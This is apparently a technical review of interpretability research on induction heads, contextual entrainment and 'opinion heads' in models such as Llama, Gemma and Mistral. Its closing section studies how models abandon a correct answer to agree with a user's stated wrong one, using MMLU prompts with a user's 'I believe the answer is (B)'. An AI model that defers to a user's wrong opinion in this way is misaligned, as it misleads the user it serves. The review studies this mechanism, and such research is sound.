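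About 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads, spread over many layers, scored 0.3 or more. The highest score was 0.98. The scores form a continuum, so any list of "the induction heads" depends on the researcher's choice of cut-off.

High attention does not guarantee a large output, though. Elhage and colleagues observed that when an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text, where it reads almost nothing. They therefore also multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head reads from that position, which makes positions like the first token look less important.

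The copying score measures what a head writes. Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 random tokens and multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get its direct contribution $c_k$ to the logit of each token $k$. They subtracted the average contribution and set negative values to zero, leaving $r_k = \max(0,\, c_k - \bar c)$. Apart from details of scaling, the score is

$$\text{copying score} = 2\,\frac{r_{\text{attended}}}{\sum_k r_k} - 1$$

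where the sum runs over the tokens in the sample. It is 1 if the head raises only the attended token and −1 if it raises only others.

A head must score high on both measures to count as an induction head, and some heads score high on only one. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score. On the planet prompt, such a head might attend to the stated "B" and lower its logit. Crosbie and Shutova used only the prefix-matching score, arguing that it identifies induction heads specifically, whereas many less relevant heads also copy. Their lists could therefore include some heads with negative copying scores.

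The copying score can also be too low, because it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits. One head in a 40-layer model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20. It helped with translation, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers had to process its output before it could make the right word more likely. Researchers can run both tests on any head, including those that Chen and colleagues found to carry a stated opinion.

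### Positive eigenvalues as a test for copying

Elhage and colleagues also tested for copying without running the model on any text. They started from the table of a head's direct effects, with attended tokens as rows and affected logits as columns. As a matrix, with embedding $W_E$ and unembedding $W_U$, the table is

$$M = W_E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ that the head turns into a multiple of itself, so that $vM = \lambda v$. If the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is probably a copying head. Olsson and colleagues summarise this as

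$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

which is close to 1 for a copying head and close to 0 for a random one. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Here those entries are the effects of each token on its own logit, so a positive sum means that tokens raise their own logits on average.

An average can hide exceptions. Take an invented head and a vocabulary of two letters:

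| Attended letter | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 |
| B | +3 | −1 |

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, so the summary has its highest possible value. But when this head attends to B, it lowers the logit of B and raises that of A. Elhage and colleagues warn that such matrices are possible and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. The row for a letter is more informative than the summary for a claim about that letter alone, such as the stated B.

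The eigenvalue test also works for matching. In the two-layer model, every induction head had almost entirely positive eigenvalues in both the matrix that compares tokens and the matrix that copies them, as the proposed circuit requires. The test is much harder to apply to large models, where feed-forward blocks alter the streams that the heads read. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour, after checking that the behavioural scores agreed well with the eigenvalue tests in small models without feed-forward blocks.

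### The first evidence that the heads matter

A head can copy random tokens in a test and still contribute little to ordinary predictions. Olsson and colleagues made the much stronger claim that induction heads might produce most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

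"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracks 34 transformers through training and measures how much lower each model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. After the change, a model typically gave the correct next token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, compared with less than 1.2 times before. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither change occurred in ordinary one-layer models.

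Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma\,k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. With this change one layer is enough for prefix matching, because the key already contains the preceding token. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

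The most direct evidence came from removing heads one at a time. In small models without feed-forward blocks, induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning. In small models with feed-forward blocks, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads accounted for most of it, because heads and feed-forward blocks interact. All these models had six layers or fewer.

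The paper reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and only about 15 saved versions of each were available, so the evidence there was correlational. It notes that models might learn to combine heads across layers in many ways at once during this period, and that induction heads might be only the most visible result. The paper established that induction heads cause a large part of in-context learning in very small models, but their importance in models the size of Llama was a reasonable extrapolation.

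### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by replacing their outputs with average values, then tested whether each model could still learn a task from examples in its prompt. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

The tasks used invented labels, so a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. In the repetition task, four-letter sequences such as "X H X H" had the label "Foo" and random sequences had the label "Bar". In the word-pair tasks, the label depended on the categories of two words, for example a fruit followed by an animal. The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, or twenty for the tasks with four labels.

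| Model and task | All heads | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
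| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

In Llama, 1% is about ten heads. Removing those ten lowered performance on the repetition task by 32 percentage points, while removing ten random heads lowered it by 5. Removing 3% left the model close to guessing. The effect was smaller in InternLM2 but still several times that of removing random heads.

Heads can have more than one function, so the drop could have come from something other than induction. To test this, Crosbie and Shutova kept the heads in place and only blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, almost as much as removing the heads did. In InternLM2, it reduced accuracy to 72.1%, slightly more than removing them did. This is good evidence that the pattern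 itself matters, at least for these artificial tasks. Crosbie and Shutova did not repeat the blocking experiment on ordinary language tasks.

Removing heads on ordinary tasks gave less uniform results. When Llama judged whether a sentence was subjective, removing the top 1% of its heads eliminated 64% of the benefit of having examples, while removing random heads eliminated 12%. On film-review sentiment, removing the top 1% made the model perform worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, removing the top heads had no more effect in Llama than removing random ones.

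None of these prompts contained a stated answer to the question being asked, so it is less clear how far the results extend to agreement. In the word-pair tasks with two labels, Crosbie and Shutova excluded examples that had the same pair of categories as the query and repeated one of its words, so a prompt asking about "mango shark" could not include "mango monkey". To choose the right label, the model had to match fruit with fruit, not identical words. Although the heads were scored on matching identical random tokens, removing the heads also impaired this looser matching.

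This complicates the copying hypothesis, because the labels in those examples are evidence about the right label, and a model that uses them is doing what it should. If removing induction heads reduced a base model's agreement with a stated answer, the removal might have stopped the model from copying a letter or from using the statement as evidence. The size of the reduction would also be an unreliable measure of the heads' contribution, because other components can compensate for a missing head (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*).

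Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out other mechanisms for learning from examples. One alternative is function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that these heads are mainly responsible for learning from a few examples.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found two largely separate sets of induction heads in four base models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token-level heads copy the next token, while concept-level heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name, which may be several tokens long.

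Feucht and colleagues used words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Their prompt contained a random sequence, then one of these words, then the same random sequence again, so that the word should come next. In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They then patched one head's output from the intact run into the corrupted run, at the last token before the word should start again.

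A token-level head should make the next token more likely. To test for this, they used random tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ in place of the word. A head that carries the whole word should also help with "ax", the token after next, once "w" is in the prompt. Writing $c_2$ for that second token, the two scores for a head $h$ are

$$\text{token copying}(h) = \text{mean}\big[P(r_1 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

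$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \text{mean}\big[P(c_2 \mid h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

Few heads ranked near the top for both token-level and concept-level copying. The concept-level heads also did more than copy several tokens at a time. The largest effect any head had on a second random token was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a real name. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When "windowpane" should come next, token-level heads attend to "window", its first token, and concept-level heads attend to "ane", its last, where models tend to collect information about the whole word.

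Feucht and colleagues then removed each set of heads and asked the models to continue lists of words. Without the concept-level heads, Llama-2-7B lost much of its ability to translate words or give synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. Without the token-level heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, since either set alone was enough. Two of the other models behaved similarly. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects of removing token-level heads were less clear.

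With 32 token-level heads removed, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. When asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama-3-8B wrote a one-line expression for the same operation.

The information that concept-level heads carry does not seem to be tied to a language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the answer's meaning but not its language.

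Concept-level copying makes it harder to say what counts as plain copying. Token-level heads do plain copying in the strict sense, because they repeat tokens from the prompt. If a prompt says "The answer is Mars" and a base model, continuing in Spanish, writes "Marte", that is not plain copying in the strict sense, because the token "Marte" was not in the prompt. It could still be considered plain copying in a looser sense, because the head responsible might have responded to "Mars" in exactly the same way if the prompt had rejected that answer.

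Feucht and colleagues did not vary who stated a word or whether the surrounding text endorsed it, so their results do not show whether these factors affect concept-level heads. If the vector these heads read also encodes that the writer rejected the word, the heads' effect will depend on context, just as it would if the model were using the statement as evidence.

If a researcher removed the token-level induction heads from a base model and the model still repeated "Mars", this would not show that the model was deferring or using evidence, because the concept-level heads can copy an ordinary English word by themselves. The same problem affects tests of agreement that use biography prompts. When Mark writes that he disagrees with a claim, a concept-level head could favour "I don't think so" as well as "Disagree", and a test that looked only for repeated words would miss this effect.

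Answer letters reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Feucht and colleagues repeated their experiment with single-token words, removing the concept-level heads still hurt translation more than exact copying, but the gap was smaller. They suggest that token-level heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token, as every option letter is. A letter also has little meaning apart from the option it labels. A concept-level head that attends to the "B" in the statement might carry the letter, the option it labels (the planet Mars), or nothing that affects the answer. Experiments on lists of words cannot show which.

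## Contextual entrainment: why any mentioned token becomes more likely

Some copying does not need the repeated prefix that induction depends on. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that language models give a higher logit to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even random words. They call this contextual entrainment.

To measure it, they put a short context before a question and compare a token's logit $\ell$ with and without that context:

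$$\Delta_t = \ell(t \mid \text{context, question}) - \ell(t \mid \text{question})$$

Entrainment is a positive $\Delta_t$ for a token $t$ that appears in the context. Unlike induction, it needs no matching prefix, and its size depends on what the context means. Induction heads continue meaningless sequences as readily as meaningful ones.

### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from 15 relations in a dataset of simple facts, such as countries and their capitals. Before the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the context could be:

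- related, a true statement of the same kind ("On the inside, bananas are white.")
- irrelevant, a true statement about something else ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.")
- random, a single word from a collection of American English texts ("Promotion")
- counterfactual, a false statement of the same kind ("On the inside, bananas are green.")

The random context is the cleanest test for separating entrainment from induction. "Promotion" is the first word of the prompt, so no "are" comes before it for an induction head at the final "are" to match. In the related context, "are" does come before "white", so induction could contribute.

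The table gives the average rise in the mentioned token's logit. All the models except the last are base models.

| Model | Related | Irrelevant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 3.23 | 4.59 | 1.44 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.10 | 3.05 | 1.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.63 | 3.84 | 3.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.08 | 4.92 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 3.43 | 4.58 | 4.33 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, mentioning a random word raises its logit about as much as a related statement raises the logit of the answer it contains. A logit increase of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55. The mentioned tokens usually start with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and Niu and colleagues report that the context can make them 10 to 100 times as likely, but they usually remain unlikely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token mentioned in an irrelevant statement rose from 0.008% to 0.25% on average, while the correct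 answer fell from 38% to 35%.

A related context often made the correct answer more likely too. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but after a sentence about Russian being Russia's main language, they included "Spanish". The added sentence showed what kind of answer was wanted, which is a use of context that doesn't involve copying.

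These figures don't carry over directly to the planet prompt. The list of options already includes every letter, so "The answer is (B)" mentions B a second time, whereas Niu and colleagues compared one mention with none. The letters are also likely answers before one is stated. When the mentioned token was already a plausible answer, the rise in its logit varied a lot. It was 0.6 for the outside colours of fruit and 3.6 for the names of constellations, though both started from similar logits. A second mention of B might therefore add several logits or almost nothing.

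### False statements and model size

Counterfactual contexts had the strongest effect. The logit of "Africa" as Greece's continent rose more after "Japan is in Africa" than the logit of "Asia" did after "Japan is in Asia", and it ended higher. Neither statement is about Greece. Niu and colleagues conclude that meaning modulates a basically mechanical effect, but they do not explain why falsehood should strengthen it. A surprising word may be better evidence about the rest of a document than a predictable one. If so, part of the extra rise is prediction rather than plain copying.

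*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used the same four labels for base models of different sizes, but its counterfactual statements directly contradict the right answer, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". This is much closer to the planet prompt, because the text states a wrong answer and then repeats the words that came before it.

In the Cerebras-GPT family, the effects of the four contexts moved in different directions as the models grew:

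| Context | Rise in logit, 111 million parameters | Rise in logit, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues fitted each trend with a power law, $E(N) = aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent was −0.33 for counterfactual contexts and +0.22 for random ones, so in a model ten times as large, the effect is about half as strong in counterfactual contexts and 1.6 times as strong in random ones. The trends had the same directions in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

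Their interpretation is that larger models copy more strongly but are also better at discounting statements that conflict with what they learned in training. The numbers fit this, though the study examined only outputs, not heads. About a third of the counterfactual decline comes from a higher starting logit, which left less room for a rise. Without any context, the false answer's logit was 3.65 in the smallest model and 6.19 in the largest, presumably because larger models have learned that Munich is at least a German city. The rest of the decline comes from the false answer's lower final logit in the larger model.

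A model of any size can use the exact prefix match. If the net effect still shrinks as models grow, either the heads that use the match contribute less in larger models or other components offset them. The presence of induction heads therefore does not determine how strongly a base model follows a wrong answer. After the false statement, the wrong answer's logit was on average 5.5 higher than the right answer's in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model. In the largest, the right answer's logit was 1.0 higher, down from 2.1 without the statement.

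### Whole sentences and survey opinions

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement from single tokens to sentences and applied it to 26 models from seven families. If the context is a sentence $c$ with $n$ tokens and $q$ is the question, they compute

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\big]$$

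where $c_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the sentence before $c_i$. With the context "Paris is part of France." and the question "Which country is Tokyo in?", this measures how much more likely the model becomes to reply "Paris is part of France." A value of 2 means that each token becomes about seven times as likely, on a geometric average.

The formula scores each token given the earlier part of the sentence, so every token after the first follows a prefix that also appears in the context. When the model reaches "France", the words just before it are "Paris is part of", as in the context. Induction heads work well under these conditions, so the sentence-level measure mixes entrainment with induction, and a high value doesn't show which produced it.

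Liu and Chu compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They also let the models answer freely and counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer. The false statements were about the subject of the question, as in "Tokyo is part of France."

| Model | Rise in log-probability per token | Accuracy, no context | Accuracy after a true statement about another subject | Accuracy after a false statement about the same subject |
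|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 2.42 | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 2.32 | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 2.11 | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 2.14 | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.67 | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 1.48 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

Tuning hardly changed the rise in log-probability, but it greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. A similar rise can reduce accuracy less when the model favors its own answer by a larger margin. Yao and colleagues found this pattern for suggested letters.

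Some of the lost accuracy probably has a cause other than copying. The base version of Gemma did far worse after a true sentence about another subject than after a false answer to the question. The tuned version dropped from 80.8% to 53.2% when the context was its own earlier reply, and copying that reply should not have made it less accurate. Many of the replies scored as wrong may only have left out the expected words.

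The other half of the study used opinions. Liu and Chu took 135 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and had another language model write a supporting and an opposing statement for each. They then placed a statement about one question before a different question. For example, one prompt gives a reason for preferring neighbours who share one's language and customs, then asks how important family is. The models became more likely to repeat the statement about neighbours. Because that statement does not answer the question about family, the increase reflects repetition rather than agreement with a view about family.

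The opinions also slightly affected which side the free answers took. When the base version of Llama had given a supporting answer without any context, it gave a supporting answer again 79.8% of the time after a supporting opinion and 72.2% of the time after an opposing one. Since the opinion was about another topic, a general drift in tone could explain the 7.6-point difference.

On the opinion items, sentence-level entrainment decreased with model size, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. It also decreased for true factual statements but grew slightly for false ones, where Kukreja and colleagues saw it shrink. Different measures may explain the conflict. In "Tokyo is part of France", only the last word is false, so an average over the whole sentence can rise even if entrainment on "France" falls.

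### Finding entrainment heads with a trainable mask

Niu and colleagues looked for a set of heads whose removal would stop entrainment. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible sets, too many to test. Testing heads one at a time would miss those that matter only in combination. They therefore put an on/off switch on every head and trained the switches by gradient descent, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

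Each head $j$ has a trainable number $l_j$. At every training step the method adds random noise and passes the result through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

$$s_j = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_j + \text{noise}}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_j > \tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharp the transition is. The model then runs with each head's output multiplied by $m_j$, so a head with $m_j = 0$ contributes nothing. The noise makes the search try different combinations.

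A hard switch gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in $l_j$ usually leaves the switch where it was. The method gets around this by running the model with the hard value $m_j$ but computing gradients as if it had used the smooth value $s_j$. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\ell(\text{distracting token}) - \ell(\text{correct token}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected share of heads removed})$$

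The first two terms favor removals that put the correct answer further ahead of the distracting one, and the last term penalizes removing more heads than necessary. Niu and colleagues trained a separate mask for each relation on 80% of the data, used 10% to choose the best version and reported results on the remaining 10%.

For countries and capitals, the search removed 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. These are the average logits on the test prompts:

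| | Question only, all heads | With context, all heads | Question only, 36 heads removed | With context, 36 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Lead of the correct capital | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |

With all heads in place, the context raised the distracting capital's logit by 4.24, from 8.75 to 12.99. With the 36 heads removed, it raised that logit by only 0.14, from 7.87 to 8.01. Removing the heads did not eliminate the context's effect altogether, since it still raised the correct capital's logit by 1.72, compared with 1.17 with all heads in place. The correct capital ranked first in all four conditions, so entrainment narrowed its lead but did not change the answer.

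Removing the same heads had little effect on other tasks. Average accuracy on ten MMLU subjects fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although accuracy on virology fell by about five points.

One of Niu and colleagues' examples shows that these heads do more than copy. The prompt states that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asks for the capital of Nigeria. Removing the heads moved "Moscow" from 4th to 68th place among the possible next tokens, and moved "Berlin", which does not appear in the prompt, from 2nd to 53rd. At least some of the heads must therefore carry information related to Germany or its capital, or act on something that does. A head counts as an entrainment head because of the effect of removing the whole set it belongs to, which doesn't guarantee that the head itself copies tokens.

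### Why a trained mask tends to succeed

A prefix-matching score selects heads by where they attend, so a later ablation can still show no effect on behaviour. The mask search instead adjusts the set of heads until the correct answer has a large lead over the distracting token, and the evaluation measures that same lead. With 1,024 switches to adjust, the search will very likely find some set that does well.

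Testing on held-out prompts helps detect a mask that works only on the training prompts, but less reliably than usual here, because this relation covers just 24 countries and a few sentence templates. It also doesn't show that the selected heads normally cause entrainment. A head could be selected because it makes the correct answer less likely for an unrelated reason, or because removing it happens to change a later layer in a useful way.

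The capital-city figures show signs of this. Undoing the context's effect would return the correct answer's lead to 10.76, its value for the question alone, but the lead reached 13.20 because the training objective rewards a larger lead without limit. Removing the heads increased the lead by 0.86 even without the context. The fall in the context's effect from 4.24 to 0.14 is better evidence because it comes from comparing prompts with and without the context under the same mask.

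The search also selects different heads on different runs. When Niu and colleagues repeated it five times for capitals, it removed between 60 and 96 heads, compared with the original 36. For any two runs, the heads selected by both made up 32% to 55% of the heads selected by at least one. Random sets would overlap by only 3% to 5%, so the overlap was clearly not due to chance, but many individual heads were interchangeable.

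Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, ran a similar search and then checked the result with activation patching. Their contexts were true statements about another subject, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". If $D$ is the amount by which the context reduces the correct answer's lead, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which an intervention increases it again, then

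$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta}{D}$$

Setting 80 heads to zero gave a recovery of 1.46, so the intervention again did more than undo the context. Zheng and Shi then kept the heads but patched their outputs at the last position, replacing them with the outputs from the question alone. On 100 prompts, recovery was 0.60. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the zeroing applied at every position and the patching only at the last. But patching better measures how much of the context's effect passes through these heads at the point where the model answers, and 0.60 is well short of the full effect.

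Both results depend on which heads were chosen. Zeroing 80 random heads gave a recovery of −0.09, and patching heads that the searches had rarely selected recovered only 6.5% of the lost lead.

### Relation-specific and shared heads

For each of 15 relations, Niu and colleagues used a mask that removed between 30 and 110 heads, and the sets differed. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task or relation. Yet removing the capital-city heads also increased the correct answer's lead on other relations. On questions about a country's largest city, the lead rose from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as when that relation's own heads were removed. On questions about company headquarters, it rose from 3.94 to only 6.81, compared with 14.68 when that relation's own heads were removed.

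Zheng and Shi examined this overlap with 19 relations in four families: associations, attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. Of 2,280 test prompts, they kept the 1,722 on which the model originally preferred the right answer and the context cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5. Heads found on one relation increased the lead by 4.72 logits on that relation, by 3.16 on others in the same family, and by 2.80, more than half the original effect, on relations in other families. The order was the same in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

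Zheng and Shi infer that each search finds a mixture of general heads and heads that matter mainly for certain relations. A set of 80 heads trained on all the relations together did slightly better on average than the sets trained on single relations. It shared about 33 heads with each of those sets, compared with about 6 expected by chance. This strongly supports a common core. They also point out that 75 of the 80 general heads appear in at least one single-relation set, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets of the same size would together be expected to contain about 63 of them.

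Removing the general heads also did less damage. On separate factual questions with no distracting context, the right answer was among the model's top three tokens 82.9% of the time before the removal and 84.1% after. Removing the 80 capital-city heads instead lowered this rate to 72.2%, and lowered the rate on questions about constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%. Niu and colleagues had found little damage from removing capital-city heads, but they removed fewer than half as many.

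Liu and Chu built their shared set differently, by training a mask for each of 16 relations and keeping the heads that at least 8 of the masks removed. These made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Their training objective also limits changes to the model more tightly. It stops rewarding changes once the model favours its original reply over the context sentence, and it penalises changes to the model's predictions when there is no context.

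| Heads removed | Average rise in log-probability per token | Base Llama | Tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| Random set, same size as the shared set | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.14 |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| Each relation's own set | 0.05 | −0.31 | −0.02 |

Removing the shared heads roughly halved the effect on average across the base and tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral, but reduced it by only about a third in the base version of Llama.

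Accuracy changed much less. Across the six models, removing the shared heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on questions without context and raised it by 3.8 points on questions with context. In the base version of Gemma, the removal cut sentence-level entrainment from 2.42 to 1.26, but accuracy with context rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, compared with 61.5% without context. Either the remaining entrainment is enough to spoil nearly all of the answers, or most of the errors have another cause. The second explanation is more likely, given the trouble with the base model's replies described above.

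### The unknown overlap with induction heads

None of these four papers reports how many entrainment heads are also induction heads. The overlap would be simple to measure by computing prefix-matching and copying scores for the heads that a mask removes and comparing them with the scores of the remaining heads. Crosbie and Shutova count roughly 31 heads in Llama-3-8B with prefix-matching scores of 0.3 or more, and Niu and colleagues removed 36 heads in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of these sizes would share about one head, so even an overlap of ten would be clear evidence of a connection.

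Some overlap seems likely, because the prompts often contain text that induction heads can match. Zheng and Shi's contexts repeat the wording of the question almost exactly, and Liu and Chu's measure supplies a matching prefix for nearly every token. If induction heads make the distracting token more likely on such prompts, a mask that makes it less likely would probably remove them. A search that used only single random words as context would be more informative, since it would favour heads that copy without a match.

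The overlap is probably incomplete, though. A random word becomes more likely even when no prefix leads to it, which requires either very loose matching or heads that copy whatever they attend to, like those Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models. The drop in the likelihood of "Berlin" suggests that heads dealing with meaning are also involved, perhaps including the concept-level heads Feucht and colleagues identified.

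Removing the induction heads from a base model to stop it from copying should also eliminate most entrainment if entrainment depends on nearly the same heads. If it depends on a largely separate set, it could survive the removal, just as concept-level copying can.

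## Opinion heads: how a stated view reaches the answer

The heads described so far raise a token's logit because the token is in the prompt. Chen and colleagues looked instead for heads that carry a user's opinion, and found a small set in each of three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They argue that these heads do not copy tokens, and that most of those in Llama already have the same function in its base version. If both claims are right, a base model that repeats a stated answer is doing more than copying it. But nearly all the evidence for the first claim comes from tuned models, and the one experiment on a base model uses a prompt for which induction heads alone could produce the answer.

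### Three versions of each question

Chen and colleagues used four-choice questions from MMLU on the natural sciences, medicine and engineering. In their example, the right answer is (D), Helium, and they gave the model the question in three versions:

| Version | Change from the plain prompt | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | (D), Helium |
| Deceptive | The user adds "I believe the answer is (B)" | (B), Hydrogen |
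| Label-swapped | Helium now has the label (B) and hydrogen the label (D) | (B), Helium |

Every version ends with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token gives the model's choice.

The answer changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only the deceptive one contains an opinion. A head that carries the opinion should therefore affect the answer only in the deceptive prompt, while a head that writes out the chosen letter should affect it in both.

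The researchers started with 2,476 questions and kept those that passed four screens:

- On the plain prompt, the model gives the right letter the highest logit.
- When the right answer swaps labels with any of the wrong ones, the model follows it to its new label.
- When the right answer swaps texts with any of the wrong ones and the labels stay in place, the model again follows the right text.
- At least one of the three wrong answers, when the user states it as an opinion, gets a higher logit than the right answer.

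The two swaps remove questions where the model has only memorised a letter. If more than one wrong opinion changed the answer, the researchers used the one that won by the largest margin.

Of the questions that passed the first three screens in Llama, 32.8% also passed the last. The opinion had three chances to succeed on each question, so this rate is higher than it would be for a single wrong answer chosen at random. Because of the screening, the model agrees with the wrong opinion on 100% of the remaining questions, and the experiments measure how far an intervention lowers that percentage.

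### The opinion arrives before the answer

To find out when the opinion reaches the last position, Chen and colleagues patched the whole residual stream there, one layer at a time, from the plain run into one of the other two runs. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain answer minus the logit of the changed answer. For a patch at layer $l$, the normalised logit difference is

$$\bar{\Delta}(l) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

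where "target" means the deceptive or the label-swapped run without a patch. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the plain answer's lead. Suppose (with invented numbers) that D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 in the deceptive run. If a patch at layer 14 puts D ahead by 1, the measure is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5.

A patch at a very early layer should have no effect, even though it replaces the entire stream at the last position, because heads in later layers can still read the opinion from earlier positions. The measure starts to rise only after heads have moved information to the last position that later heads don't move there again.

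When Llama was given the label-swapped prompts, the measure stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. With the deceptive prompts, it began to rise around layer 12. Some information about the opinion therefore reaches the last position about five layers before the model picks out an answer. Chen and colleagues call the earlier step opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval.

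They also used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate stream by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the final layer. Through layer 16, the four letters had roughly equal probabilities in both the plain and the deceptive runs, so the information arriving from layer 12 onwards does not yet favour B in a form that the output layer can use. In these prompts, the early heads therefore aren't doing the simplest kind of copying, in which heads attend to "B" and raise its logit directly.

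Retrieval starts after layer 17 in Mistral and after layer 27 in Gemma. Any cut-off for the measure between 0.050 and 0.131 leaves the starting layer unchanged in each of the three models.

### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched one head's output at a time, again at the last position. In the label-swapped prompts, the heads with large effects were concentrated at layer 17 and later. In the deceptive prompts, these late heads also had large effects, as did a few heads several layers earlier. Heads' effects in the two kinds of prompt were strongly correlated among the late heads (r = 0.85) but only weakly among the early ones (r = 0.26). The early heads with the largest effects in the deceptive prompts are the opinion heads, and the late heads with the largest effects in the label-swapped prompts are the answer retrieval heads.

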